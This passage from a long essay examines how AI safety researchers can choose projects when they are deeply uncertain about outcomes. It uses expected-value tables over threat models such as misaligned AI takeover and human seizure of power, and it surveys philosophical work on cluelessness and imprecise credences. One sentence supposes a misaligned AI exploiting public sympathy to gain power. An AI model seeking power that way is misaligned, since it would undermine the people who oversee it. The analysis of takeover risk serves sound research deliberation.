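| Competitive dynamics | Earlier deployment | 16.6% | 7% |

(The 17% is the 9% plus the fall of 8 points that Saeri and colleagues report.)

The technique's expected benefits and harms nearly balance. Its expected value is +0.09 if we weight its values by the first column of percentages and −0.05 if we use the second. Even rounding can change the sign, because the first result would be slightly negative if the figure for misalignment were 16% instead of 17%.

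Those two results are not a sound basis for any decision, because the categories overlap and are much broader than the threat models. The experts took power centralization to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than the end of human control. But the averages give no sign that experts as a group consider one of these dangers much more likely than the others, and the technique would need a clear difference of that kind.

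Experts also disagree more than the averages show. The 95% interval for power centralization, 12.1% to 24.8%, measures uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of the experts' answers. At least 34 experts rated each risk, so an interval this wide suggests that their answers have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 19 points or more. Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophe. They found more disagreement about misalignment and power centralization, which have no track record to go by, than about risks such as cybercrime.

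The study cannot show how many experts would approve of the technique. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures for misalignment and power centralization come partly from different people. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't.

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has larger samples but combines the threat models in its main question. Respondents estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the December 2024 round, which surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Of the researchers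 who answered, 51% said at least 10%, and 26% said at least 25%. Only about 10% of the people invited responded.

The median had been 5% a year earlier. Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event before it began, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The gap is partly because the audience had chosen to attend and the question was worded slightly differently.

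Even an accurate total probability would not show whether the technique helps. Two researchers could both answer 10%, one assigning 8% to misaligned takeover and 2% to a seizure of power by humans, and the other assigning the reverse. The technique would be worth about +0.6 by the first researcher's credences and about −0.4 by the second's. Some researchers may also not count a human dictatorship as a loss of power for humanity.

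In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how concerned they were about separate dangers, but not how likely they thought each one was. TIME (2024) describes a list of 11 scenarios over the next 30 years, including authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Gizmodo reports that a majority of the researchers were extremely or substantially concerned about that one. Concern mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be, and people can be extremely concerned about several things at once. The answers show that fear of the second threat model is common among AI researchers, but they can't be turned into credences.

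People who work on AI safety don't agree on the threat model. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, in which each was asked for the most likely way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Seven accepted the story of misaligned takeover to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, since the interviews didn't all cover the same ground. Some experts emphasized slower processes, such as extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. The sample included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential safety organization known for taking the takeover story very seriously.

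Most people's credences also aren't precise enough to capture a change of 4.4 points. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that probabilities can be nothing more than guesses. Someone who thinks in multiples of ten can't assign 45% to each of two threat models. They would have to assign 40% to one and 50% to the other, and the technique would be worth −0.1 or +1.7 depending on which one got the 50%.

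### Whether a close call matters

One might reply that the choice hardly matters when the expected value is so close to zero. A researcher who turns down the technique when its expected value is +0.8 gives up 0.8. A researcher who goes ahead loses 0.1 in expectation if better information would have led to credences of 40%, 50% and 10%. Both amounts are small compared with the possible outcomes of +10 and −8.

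This is right about small errors, and it is a good reason not to spend a month choosing between 44% and 45%. But as with Karnofsky's 51 to 49, an amount that is small compared with the stakes can still be large compared with anything else the researcher could do. Suppose each unit of value is worth a thousand lives, and the best alternative outside AI would save ten. If the technique's expected value is +0.8, choosing the alternative instead saves 790 fewer lives in expectation. If it is −0.1, pursuing the technique loses a hundred lives in expectation, and the ten that the alternative would have saved. People who go into AI safety because the stakes are large can't also treat this choice as trivial because its expected value is a small fraction of those stakes.

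The actual result in the example will be +10, −8 or −1, not an expected value like +0.8 or −0.1. Even at the break-even point, there is a 49% chance of −8. A person who cares only about expected value has already taken this into account and can be indifferent. But many people think causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, and they may not find two options with the same expected value equally acceptable.

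The reply also depends on the researcher's credences being nearly right, and the spread of opinion gives little reason to think they are. The technique's +0.8 is halfway between the −3.7 and +5.3 that the two colleagues calculated. Suppose that after enough thought the researcher would agree with one of them, but has no idea which. Then there is an even chance that the researcher would later judge going ahead to be a mistake that lost 3.7, and an even chance that they would later judge staying away to be a mistake that gave up 5.3.

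## Simple and complex cluelessness

A researcher who expects to end up agreeing with one of two colleagues, but can't tell which, seems to be in a worse position than someone who is merely unsure how things will turn out. Nobody knows the remote effects of their actions, and hardly anyone stops helping strangers because of it. Philosophers have tried to say when such ignorance matters. Their examples come mostly from charity and everyday life, but involve the same problem the researcher has, which is how to choose between two acts when most of the consequences can't be foreseen.

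### Mirror-image stories

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected that if nearly all the consequences of an act lie in a future we know nothing about, a consequentialist has almost no idea which acts are right. An act goes on having consequences long after anyone can foresee them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) gives the example of Johann Kühberger, who as a boy reportedly saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

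The remote effects of an action do not fade with time, and Hilary Greaves explains why in *Cluelessness* (2016). Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays both people by a few seconds, and they then delay others. If any of these people conceives a child that day, the delay will almost certainly change which child is conceived, and that child will spend a lifetime doing things the other would not have done. The good and bad effects cancel only partly, and the remainder tends to grow as effects accumulate. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total is on average about 8 units from zero after 100 effects, and about 80 units after 10,000.

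Greaves therefore accepts that we can't know which of two acts will turn out better. She replies to Lenman that we don't have to, because we can choose by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If the chance of the dictator is *p* either way and the harm is *D*, both acts have an expected harm of *p* × *D*, so these remote effects don't affect the comparison, however large they are. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and does not think it is a problem.

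Lenman had rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, under which we should give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Without some restriction, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all we know is that each cover has a single color. Our credence that the book is red should be 50% if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 25% if we divide them into red, blue, green and yellow.

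Greaves concedes that nobody knows how to state the right restriction. But she thinks we would lose too much by giving up the principle altogether. We rely on something like it when we assign a 50% chance of heads to a coin we know nothing about, and statisticians do when they analyze a medical trial without assuming in advance that the drug works. She argues that some restricted version must be correct, and that it clearly applies to a story and its exact mirror image.

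### When the stories don't match

Some remote effects have no mirror image. Greaves speaks of complex cluelessness when a choice between two acts meets three conditions:

1. We have some reasons to expect the remote consequences of the first act to be systematically and substantially better.
2. We have some reasons to expect the same of the second act.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

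Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Charity evaluators recommend it largely because of the young children it saves from malaria, and they have fairly good data on that. But saving children also affects the size of the population. More children grow up and have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Even if we knew that the population would grow, we would still have to decide whether that was good. When foreign donors pay for health care, citizens may also put less pressure on their governments to provide it.

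The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are about different things, so we can't match each argument with a counterpart on the other side. Inconclusive arguments on both sides also don't justify giving each answer a probability of exactly 50%, so the principle of indifference doesn't help here.

In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and they may grow up more charitable and give to causes like malaria prevention. Helping her could then have the same effects as funding bednets. The opposite story, in which hearing about kindness makes children less charitable, is less plausible.

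Yim is right that there is no sharp boundary between simple and complex cluelessness, since an inventive person can find some systematic effect in almost any act. But Greaves's conditions require reasons to expect a substantial difference, and a long chain of guesses rarely provides such reasons. If a story has five steps and each has a one in ten chance, the whole story has a one in 100,000 chance. This is less reassuring to someone who counts effects over billions of years, because the final effect might be large enough to make up for its low probability.

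Greaves thinks complex cases are common. Her three conditions fit the decision to go to war, to have children, or even to give up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralyzed. She allows that the distress some donors feel about bednets may be excessive, or may come from something other than the three conditions.

### Three research projects

The hypothetical technique easily meets the first two conditions, because it would help prevent a misaligned takeover but also help people seize power. In one way it is a harder case than the bednets, since most of its value depends on how it changes what people and AI systems do later. Bednets save children now, so a donor who ignores the long run still has a reason to buy them.

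Whether it meets the third condition is debatable. Someone knows how to weigh the reasons, and gets +0.8, if they have good grounds for credences of 45%, 45% and 10%, but not if they chose those figures only to fill in the table.

Suppose a typing error in the paper describing the technique delays its publication by a day. The delay will change who reads the paper and when, whom they talk to about it, and perhaps which children they have. For any disaster the delay might cause, there is a matching one it might prevent, so these effects are a case of simple cluelessness.

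But the delay also has a small systematic effect, as we would expect from Yim's argument, because it keeps the technique out of use for another day. Suppose the whole value of the project comes from having the technique six months sooner and builds up evenly over that time. A day is then worth 1/182 of the total. The typing error loses about 0.055 if the main danger is misaligned takeover, and gains about 0.044 if it is a seizure of power. The sign of the delay's value is exactly as uncertain as the sign of the technique's. The researcher doesn't have to consider it separately, because anyone who has decided that the technique is worth publishing has also decided that sooner is better.

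The third project is a private study of accidental sign errors in training. A programmer who gets a plus or minus sign wrong can train a system to do the opposite of what was intended, as once happened with GPT-2, an early language model. Steve Byrnes used this example in a forum discussion that Michael St. Jules started with *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (2021). S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. St. Jules worried that preventing extinction could increase them, since an AI that killed everyone and had no interest in conscious beings might leave a world with little suffering.

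Byrnes thought it clearly better in expectation for a researcher to spend some time thinking about sign errors than for nobody to do so, even though the researcher might do a poor job or come across something dangerous and publish it. As an analogy, he imagined two equally skilled teams that each get an hour with the rulebook of a new board game. One team studies it and the other watches television. The first team's plans may turn out to be bad, but Byrnes would still bet on that team.

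St. Jules agreed that unpublished research is mostly harmless, apart from the time it takes, but he did not think this made it good in expectation if one is uncertain enough. He said that learning about sign errors had been useful and had changed how he acted, but that one of the main effects was to make him more clueless about nearly every other project. He thought that published results might help people with different priorities, or draw attention away from problems the researcher considers more important.

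Byrnes has the better argument about this project. The case for it is specific, while the case against it is mostly that the world is complicated and anything might happen. The project therefore meets the first condition but hardly the second. Byrnes made a similar point using the example of a firefighter, who doesn't stop to wonder what else might happen if the wall gets wet. He thought cluelessness gets its force from "a strong and compelling upside story weighed against a strong and compelling downside story".

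St. Jules replied that this was exactly what he had in mind for much of AI safety. They agreed that their real disagreement was about proportions. Byrnes thought that most technical safety work, though not all, is good under some plausible views and harmless under the rest. St. Jules expected much more of it to be good under some views and harmful under others. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had found that whenever he looked into funding an AI-related project, it seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good. Byrnes answered that Muehlhauser was writing about governance, and that he himself would expect more such conflicts there than in technical research.

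St. Jules's test for a conflict between two effects was "Could a reasonable person disagree?", and he assumed the answer was yes until someone had worked through the details. Many projects that are good on one's own best guess would fail this test. Whether that should count against them depends on what it means to be unable to weigh reasons.

### Imprecise credences

The simplest response is that such cases are not special, and a rational person settles on some credences and calculates expected value as usual. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct. Mogensen calls it naive, because he thinks a single precise probability badly understates our ignorance of a donation's remote effects.

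The alternative is an imprecise credence, which is represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. The set contains every function that the evidence does not rule out. A researcher might have one function that gives misaligned takeover a 20% probability, another that gives it 70%, and many in between, with no view about which is best. Since each function gives its own expected value for a project, the researcher needs a new rule for choosing between projects.

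Mogensen uses this idea to compare the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. At the time, the evaluator GiveWell estimated that the first saved a young child's life for just under $4,500. The second spent about $7,500 per wish. Mogensen's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Differences in expected value between acts come almost entirely from their possible long-term effects.
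2. Our evidence about these effects is so incomplete and ambiguous that a rational person's credences about them are imprecise.
3. A rational person prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected value under every probability function in the set. An option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value under all of them. This rule is called maximality.
4. The functions in the set are spread out enough that at least one of them ranks Make-A-Wish above the Against Malaria Foundation.

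It follows that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity. They need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

To support the first premise, Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a change in the risk a hundred million times smaller would still matter as much as the one life a donation saves. Most people who go into AI safety for the sake of the long-term future can't reject this premise, though someone who judges a project only by its effects over the next few decades could reject it.

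Defenders of precise credences reject the second premise. The third has rivals. One is to judge each option by its lowest expected value in the set, but Mogensen finds this too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. Another permits an option only if it is best under at least one function. That rule can differ from maximality when there are three or more options, but the two agree when the only choice is whether to do a project. Mogensen claims only that maximality is plausible enough that we shouldn't draw conclusions that conflict with it.

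The fourth premise is the weakest because, as Mogensen says, it rests largely on intuition. There is no accepted theory of how wide a set of credences should be. The set does not always have to include every chance the evidence leaves open, as a counterexample from the philosopher James Joyce shows. In his example, an urn holds biased coins, and every coin that favors heads has a partner that favors tails to the same degree. The chance that a randomly drawn coin lands heads could be almost anything, yet the right credence is exactly 50%.

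Mogensen is inclined to believe that the malaria charity is better, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports this conclusion without playing down our uncertainty. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that he himself leaves out some of the deepest sources of uncertainty, including important considerations that nobody has thought of. It also objects that he never argues directly that maximality is better than trusting one's intuition.

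Greaves doubts maximality for a different reason. If both options are permissible, the choice seems like that of a hungry donkey between two equal piles of hay, which should just pick one. But people facing complex cluelessness feel that something deeper is wrong. She finds it more promising, as a preliminary idea, to say that there is no definite fact about whether either option is permissible.

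### Fragile credences

Gregory Lewis agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that putting numbers on hard questions and moving on is too glib. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, he tries to explain what is wrong with it while keeping precise credences, by focusing on how easily a credence would change. He is willing to make a best guess about the long-term effects of bednets and add that he is very unsure of it.

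A credence is resilient if further evidence or thought would probably change it little, and fragile if further evidence or thought would probably change it a lot. Someone who has watched a coin land heads about half the time in ten thousand tosses has a resilient credence of 50% that it will land heads next time. Someone who gives each of two boxers they know nothing about a 50% chance of winning has a fragile credence, since a few minutes of reading about the boxers could move it far from 50%.

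Lewis thinks the main difference between simple and complex cluelessness is whether further study would help. No amount of study will reveal which way to move your hand to prevent hurricanes, so it makes sense to ignore the question. It is also very hard to know whether economic growth is good in the long run, but a month of work on that question would probably change a careful person's answer. A donor who spends five minutes on such a question and concludes that the effects balance out has made a reasonable guess but stopped too early. Lewis would act on that estimate if the donor had only five minutes, or if a thousand years of thought had led to the same one.

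The remedy is therefore more inquiry into important questions on which progress is possible. Suppose again that careful thought would lead the researcher to agree with one of the two colleagues, with an even chance of each. Going ahead with the technique now has an expected value of +0.8. A researcher who thinks first will go ahead only if the technique looks like +5.3 and will otherwise drop it, which raises the expected value to +2.65. This assumes that thinking moves the researcher closer to the truth and does not just replace one guess with another.

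Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, also tries to explain cluelessness without imprecise credences, but is less optimistic about quick guesses. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Trammell predicts that there is a period of thinking during which our guesses are no better than random. This period might last a fraction of a second or thousands of years, and thinking is worth starting only if we expect to get past it soon enough. Lewis believes it is short for most questions.

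### Where the two accounts disagree

On both accounts, the researcher has reason to distrust the credences of 45%, 45% and 10%. To see how much the choice of account matters, suppose the researcher trusts those credences only partly, so that a share *e* of all credence could belong to any of the three threat models.

The technique's expected value is lowest if the whole of this share belongs to a seizure of power, where the technique is worth −8, and highest if it belongs to misaligned takeover, where it is worth +10. The expected value therefore ranges from

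0.8 × (1 − *e*) − 8*e* to 0.8 × (1 − *e*) + 10*e*.

The lower end reaches zero when 0.8 = 8.8*e*, so *e* is 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, some functions in the set give the technique a positive expected value and others a negative one, so on the imprecise account the sign is indeterminate. At the threshold, the least favorable function gives the three threat models about 41%, 50% and 9%. These are close to the original credences because a small shift is enough to bring the technique's expected value to zero.

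The table shows the range for the technique and for the second project, the study of unintended goals, which was worth +10, −1 and −1.

| Untrusted share *e* | Technique | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.8 | +3.95 |
| 5% | +0.4 to +1.3 | +3.7 to +4.3 |
| 20% | −1.0 to +2.6 | +3.0 to +5.2 |
| 50% | −3.6 to +5.4 | +1.5 to +7.0 |

The second project remains good under every function until *e* reaches about 80%, so a researcher can have very imprecise credences about what will go wrong and still be sure that some projects are worth doing.

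On the precise account, the technique's expected value stays at +0.8 in every row. A researcher who distrusts the credences has a reason to investigate, but they remain the best guess until the investigation changes them, so a researcher who had to decide today would go ahead. On the imprecise account, a researcher with an *e* of 20% would have no such basis for going ahead.

An indeterminate sign differs from an expected value of zero. If the two options were exactly tied, any improvement to the technique would make it the better choice. But suppose *e* is 20% and the researcher improves the technique by 0.5 under every threat model. The range becomes −0.5 to +3.1, so the sign is still indeterminate.

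Few people could honestly claim an *e* below 9%. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues disagreed by far more than that about the chance of catastrophe. If imprecise credences are the right response to such disagreement, the technique is a clear case of complex cluelessness.

### Is imprecision worth it?

Critics object that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. If *e* is 8%, the technique is good under every function, but if *e* is 10%, the technique's sign is indeterminate. A researcher who can't say whether a credence should be 45% or 41% probably can't say whether *e* should be 8% or 10%. Lewis adds that we have very little insight into which set of functions represents our beliefs, and that adding one function to the set can change the verdict.

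The usual reply is that the exact endpoints seldom matter. Someone who thinks *e* is well above 9% doesn't have to say whether it is 20% or 30%, because the verdict is the same. Mogensen also mentions that a set can have fuzzy edges, so that a function belongs to it to some degree. A small mistake about *e* only changes the verdict from "good" to "can't tell", whereas a small mistake about a precise credence can change it to "harmful".

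This doesn't answer Lewis's complaint that maximality gives every function in the set a veto. When *e* is 20%, the least favorable function assigns the whole untrusted share to a seizure of power, giving the three threat models probabilities of 36%, 56% and 8%. The researcher may find this function less plausible than most of the others, and it seems wasteful to ignore that. Lewis would weight the functions, even roughly, by how plausible they seem, which leads back to a single expected value. A defender of imprecision can say that the weights are as uncertain as the credences were, but should then explain why rough weights are worse than none.

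Lewis's best evidence that rough guesses are useful comes from forecasting. In December 2017 he estimated a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019, although he knew very little about the politics of the 27 countries involved. None of them did. Across his forecasts, many on similarly unfamiliar subjects, his average Brier score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. A person who refused to bet because their credences were imprecise would have missed many good bets.

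But forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right, and they can often start from how frequently similar things have happened. Nobody has a scored record of predicting which kind of AI catastrophe will occur. Lewis replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond such frequencies, for example when they hear a rumor that an official is about to lose his job, and that the long-term questions differ only in degree. Even if he is right, the record shows only that quick guesses beat chance. The technique requires much more than that, because a useful guess can still be off by more than 4.4 points.

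A best guess is always available, as Lewis's argument assumes, but it sometimes depends on an arbitrary choice. Suppose the researcher has no idea where the untrusted share belongs and divides it equally among the three threat models. The technique is worth an average of +0.33 across them, so its expected value stays positive however large *e* is. Now suppose the researcher counts a seizure of power by a government and one by a company as separate threat models, with the technique worth −8 in each. The average across the four is −1.75, and the expected value becomes negative once *e* exceeds about 31%. The colored books raised the same problem. The researcher could instead use judgment to divide the share, as forecasters do, but the share is untrusted because the researcher lacked confidence in that judgment.

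Imprecise credences can permit someone to turn down a guaranteed profit, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed with a pair of bets. The first pays $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a precise credence in rain will want at least one of them, because the first is favorable below 60% and the second above 40%. But if someone's credence runs from 30% to 70%, each bet is good under some credences in that range and bad under others, and maximality permits them to turn down both. Similarly, if a second technique were worth −8 under misaligned takeover and +10 under a seizure of power, the two techniques together would be worth +2 under either, but a researcher who judged them one at a time could reject both. Mogensen answers that a series of choices can be irrational even if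 each one is permissible. That is reasonable, but it means that applying maximality to one project at a time risks missing the value of a combination.

Lewis also worries that imprecise credences may never respond to evidence. If someone's credence that a coin will land heads covers everything between 0 and 100%, it will still cover that range after a thousand tosses, because for any result the original set contains a credence function that the result would barely change. This is a serious problem for someone who claims complete ignorance, but less so for someone who partly trusts their credences. Suppose the researcher gets a result that is twice as likely if misaligned takeover is the main danger as otherwise. On the precise account, the technique's expected value rises from +0.8 to about +3.7. On the imprecise account, the value of *e* above which its sign is indeterminate rises from 9%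 to about 40%. A researcher with an *e* of 20% could now be sure that the technique is good in expectation, while one with an *e* of 50% would still need more evidence.

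## Consequences nobody has thought of

So far, the researcher has had to divide credence among three threat models, knowing what the technique is worth under each. But a project can also have consequences that nobody has thought of, and the table has no row for those. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to do good for the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and it might never have occurred to them that advancing science could matter far more.

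Unawareness means not having thought of some possible consequences, or having thought of them only in rough outline. Even a familiar description like "misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous number of possible futures, and someone who has never pictured most of them can't easily say how bad they would be on average.

Unawareness of some consequences can undermine a verdict even if people who disagree about the known threat models would all reach it. The study of unintended goals held up well against imprecise credences because it could never do worse than −1, but that limit doesn't apply to consequences nobody has foreseen.

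Suppose a share *u* of credence goes to cases where an unforeseen consequence matters most, and the project's value in those cases could be anything from −*w* to +*w*. The table shows how large *u* must be for the least favorable function to give each project an expected value of zero.

| Worst value of an unforeseen consequence (−*w*) | Technique | Study of unintended goals |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 7% | 28% |
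| −50 | 1.6% | 7% |
| −100 | 0.8% | 4% |

If unforeseen consequences can be ten times as large as the ones in the original table, a 4% chance that they dominate is enough to make the sign of the safer project indeterminate.

### DiGiovanni's argument

In a series of posts in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that nobody can currently tell which acts do the most good overall. The argument concerns impartial altruism, which gives moral weight to everyone an act affects, however distant in space or time. *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument with three premises.

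1. The normative premise: we are justified in preferring one act to another for its total consequences only if we expect them to be better.
2. The conceptual premise: if our grasp of two acts' consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect either act's to be better, or to expect them to be equally good. The acts are then incomparable.
3. The empirical premise: where the whole future is at stake, our grasp of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

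DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another because of its total consequences. Mogensen reached a similar conclusion about two charities, but DiGiovanni's covers every choice, including between doing a project and doing nothing. He doesn't claim that unforeseen consequences are mostly bad, and he allows for other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

The first premise uses the word "expect" loosely. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine an idealized version of ourselves that has the same evidence but can take every possible consequence into account. We expect one act to be better if we have grounds, perhaps rough and informal ones, for thinking that this idealized self would give it the higher expected value. We don't have to know what the idealized self would conclude, or do the calculation ourselves.

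The second premise depends on a difference between uncertainty and unawareness. Suppose act B would save two more lives than act A in one situation, but A would save one more life than B in another that is three times as likely. Someone who knows this can work out that A is better without knowing which situation will arise, but someone with only a vague idea of what would happen in each situation can't.

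Greaves and MacAskill deny that this difference matters. They argue that we lack information in both cases and can still make tradeoffs between the possibilities as we see them. DiGiovanni replies that impartial values apply to outcomes in full detail, such as how each person's life goes, and not to rough descriptions. If we put a number on "misaligned AI takes over", the number depends partly on our guesses about the missing details, and he thinks many different numbers would be equally justified.

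The earlier argument for imprecise credences also applies to the values of outcomes. For the invented technique, we would have to question the values +10, −8 and −1 as well as the credences.

### A safety project and four futures

DiGiovanni's worked case is a project on safeguards for models that may be misaligned. He assumes that its long-run value comes from how it changes the odds of four outcomes. In the first three, some group settles the course of the future for good and spreads into space. The group is either misaligned AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans. The fourth outcome is everything else, including a catastrophe that keeps anyone from Earth from reaching the stars. The project's value is

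Δ*p*₁ × *v*₁ + Δ*p*₂ × *v*₂ + Δ*p*₃ × *v*₃ + Δ*p*₄ × *v*₄,

where each Δ*p* is the project's effect on the probability of an outcome and each *v* is the value of that outcome. The four changes add up to zero, because any probability that one outcome loses must go to the others.

DiGiovanni then calculates the total for several pairs of estimates. In the first pair, only the value of a future under benevolent humans changes.

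| Who settles the future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Value of the project** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both columns, the project makes a future under misaligned AI less likely and a future under benevolent humans more likely, as its designers intend. But in the second column, the future under benevolent humans is worth less than the one under misaligned AI.

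The sign changes when the value of a future under benevolent humans falls below 1.42, about twice the value given to one under misaligned AI. The threshold is that high because only half of the probability taken from misaligned AI goes to benevolent humans, and nearly all the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing. If all of it went to benevolent humans, the threshold would be 0.7. The second estimate, 0.2, is well below that, so it would still make the project harmful.

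DiGiovanni calls the ranges behind these figures "wild guesses". He lets the value of a future under benevolent humans vary from 0.2 to 2, and under misaligned AI from 0 to 1. The ranges overlap, so the future under misaligned AI could be the better one, which many people will find absurd. He allows this because the outcome depends on more than anyone's initial values. For example, humans might think less carefully than AI systems before making irreversible choices, be less cooperative, or be more stubborn about philosophy.

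An alignment research project can fail because the outcome it aims at may not be better, or because it may not bring that outcome about. Work on safeguards might speed up AI development or make companies complacent. It might also attract people who would otherwise have reduced the risk more effectively, or worsen a race that ends in a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

In another pair of estimates, DiGiovanni first assumes that the project lowers the chance of a future under misaligned AI by half a percentage point, then that it raises that chance by the same amount. The extra percentage point comes out of the probability of "everything else", which he values at 0.5 in this pair, compared with 0 for misaligned AI, so the project's value falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

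The example shows that modest-looking changes reverse the sign if the ranges are as wide as DiGiovanni says. But he chose the ranges, so the example can't show that a reasonable person has to accept them. Someone who is confident that benevolent humans would do at least three times as well as misaligned AI, and that the first column of probabilities is about right, can reject the second estimate and consider the project good. The third premise is about whether anyone is entitled to that much confidence.

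### How little we know about the long run

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even someone with imprecise credences should not take seriously any probability function under which work on AI risk saves only one life per $100,000 in expectation. If every reasonable function puts the benefit above that, the work is clearly worth doing, however much the functions disagree about the exact figure.

DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how often work on AI risk could backfire. Their claim rules out harm as well as a very small benefit. Nielsen, who has thought about the subject for years, believes that many alignment researchers have made human extinction more likely. He may be wrong, but his view is hard to call unreasonable. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is more plausible if they mean the best available work on AI risk, because a donor can avoid the projects most likely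 to do harm. It is much less plausible as a defence of any particular alignment project.

The history of attempts to improve the long-run future also supports DiGiovanni's view. Warning about the dangers of advanced AI seemed obviously good, but the warnings may have helped inspire the companies now building it. Faster technological progress has been good for people on the whole, but it may do harm if it mainly leaves less time for alignment. These discoveries reversed judgments that had seemed secure, and DiGiovanni thinks more will probably follow.

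Past reversals suggest that the next consideration could reverse the verdict on a given project, but they don't show how likely that is. We remember the considerations that reversed a verdict and tend to forget the many that didn't. We would need a list of both to estimate the chance.

Elias Schmied, who compiled the list of ways safety work can do harm, raised a more direct doubt in a comment on the 2026 summary. He had looked at the downsides DiGiovanni proposes for promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism, and was still skeptical that they could outweigh the intuitive benefits. This is a reasonable way to resist the third premise, which is that *every* pair of acts is beyond comparison, because one clear exception would refute it.

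### Whether unknown effects cancel

If we have no idea whether a project's unforeseen consequences are good or bad, perhaps we should treat them as averaging zero. The technique's expected value would then be 0.8 × (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of our credence on unforeseen consequences, so it would stay positive unless *u* is 100%.

MacAskill has defended this approach for the effects our acts have on who is born over the coming thousands of years. These effects are an example of what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, and the approach works well for them. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, has similarly said that if he has no idea what future surprises will look like, and no reason to think they will make an event more or less likely, he doesn't change his credence in the event.

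DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the net direction of unforeseen effects is no reason to think they balance exactly. We also have some ambiguous evidence about them. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems realizes that a misaligned AI could exploit public sympathy to gain power. This is a new consideration against the campaign, and it might also be a sign that there are more like it still to be found. If the campaigner had assumed that the undiscovered effects balance exactly, that assumption would now be hard to maintain, but it is unclear how much more pessimistic the campaigner should become.

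We also can't simply extrapolate from the considerations we have. If a researcher has thought of seven ways a project could help and three ways it could harm, the undiscovered ones might have the same proportions. But someone who wants to do the project has probably spent more time looking for ways it could help, and another researcher might be unusually good at spotting disasters. DiGiovanni also mentions that we tend to notice ideas we find interesting, and that communities pass the same ideas around. These biases point in different directions, and nobody knows how large they are.

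Robi Rahman, commenting on the 2026 summary, called this good news because if new information shows which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the information suggests several different corrections whose overall effect is ambiguous. This differs from having no information and from having information that favors one side.

He is right that the assumption that unforeseen consequences cancel exactly needs an argument, but people who rely on it usually need something weaker. The study of unintended goals has an expected value of +3.95 from known effects. At a *u* of 10%, its overall expected value stays positive as long as unforeseen consequences average better than about −36. Its defender therefore has to claim only that no reasonable estimate of their average is that low. For the technique, the average would have to be better than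 about −7, which is much harder to be sure of.

### The same limits in everyday life

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people face the same difficulties in ordinary decisions. People who change jobs have no precise model of what will happen and are unaware of some of the consequences. If they can still have good reasons to prefer one job over another, it is not clear why they can't have good reasons to prefer one way of helping the world over another.

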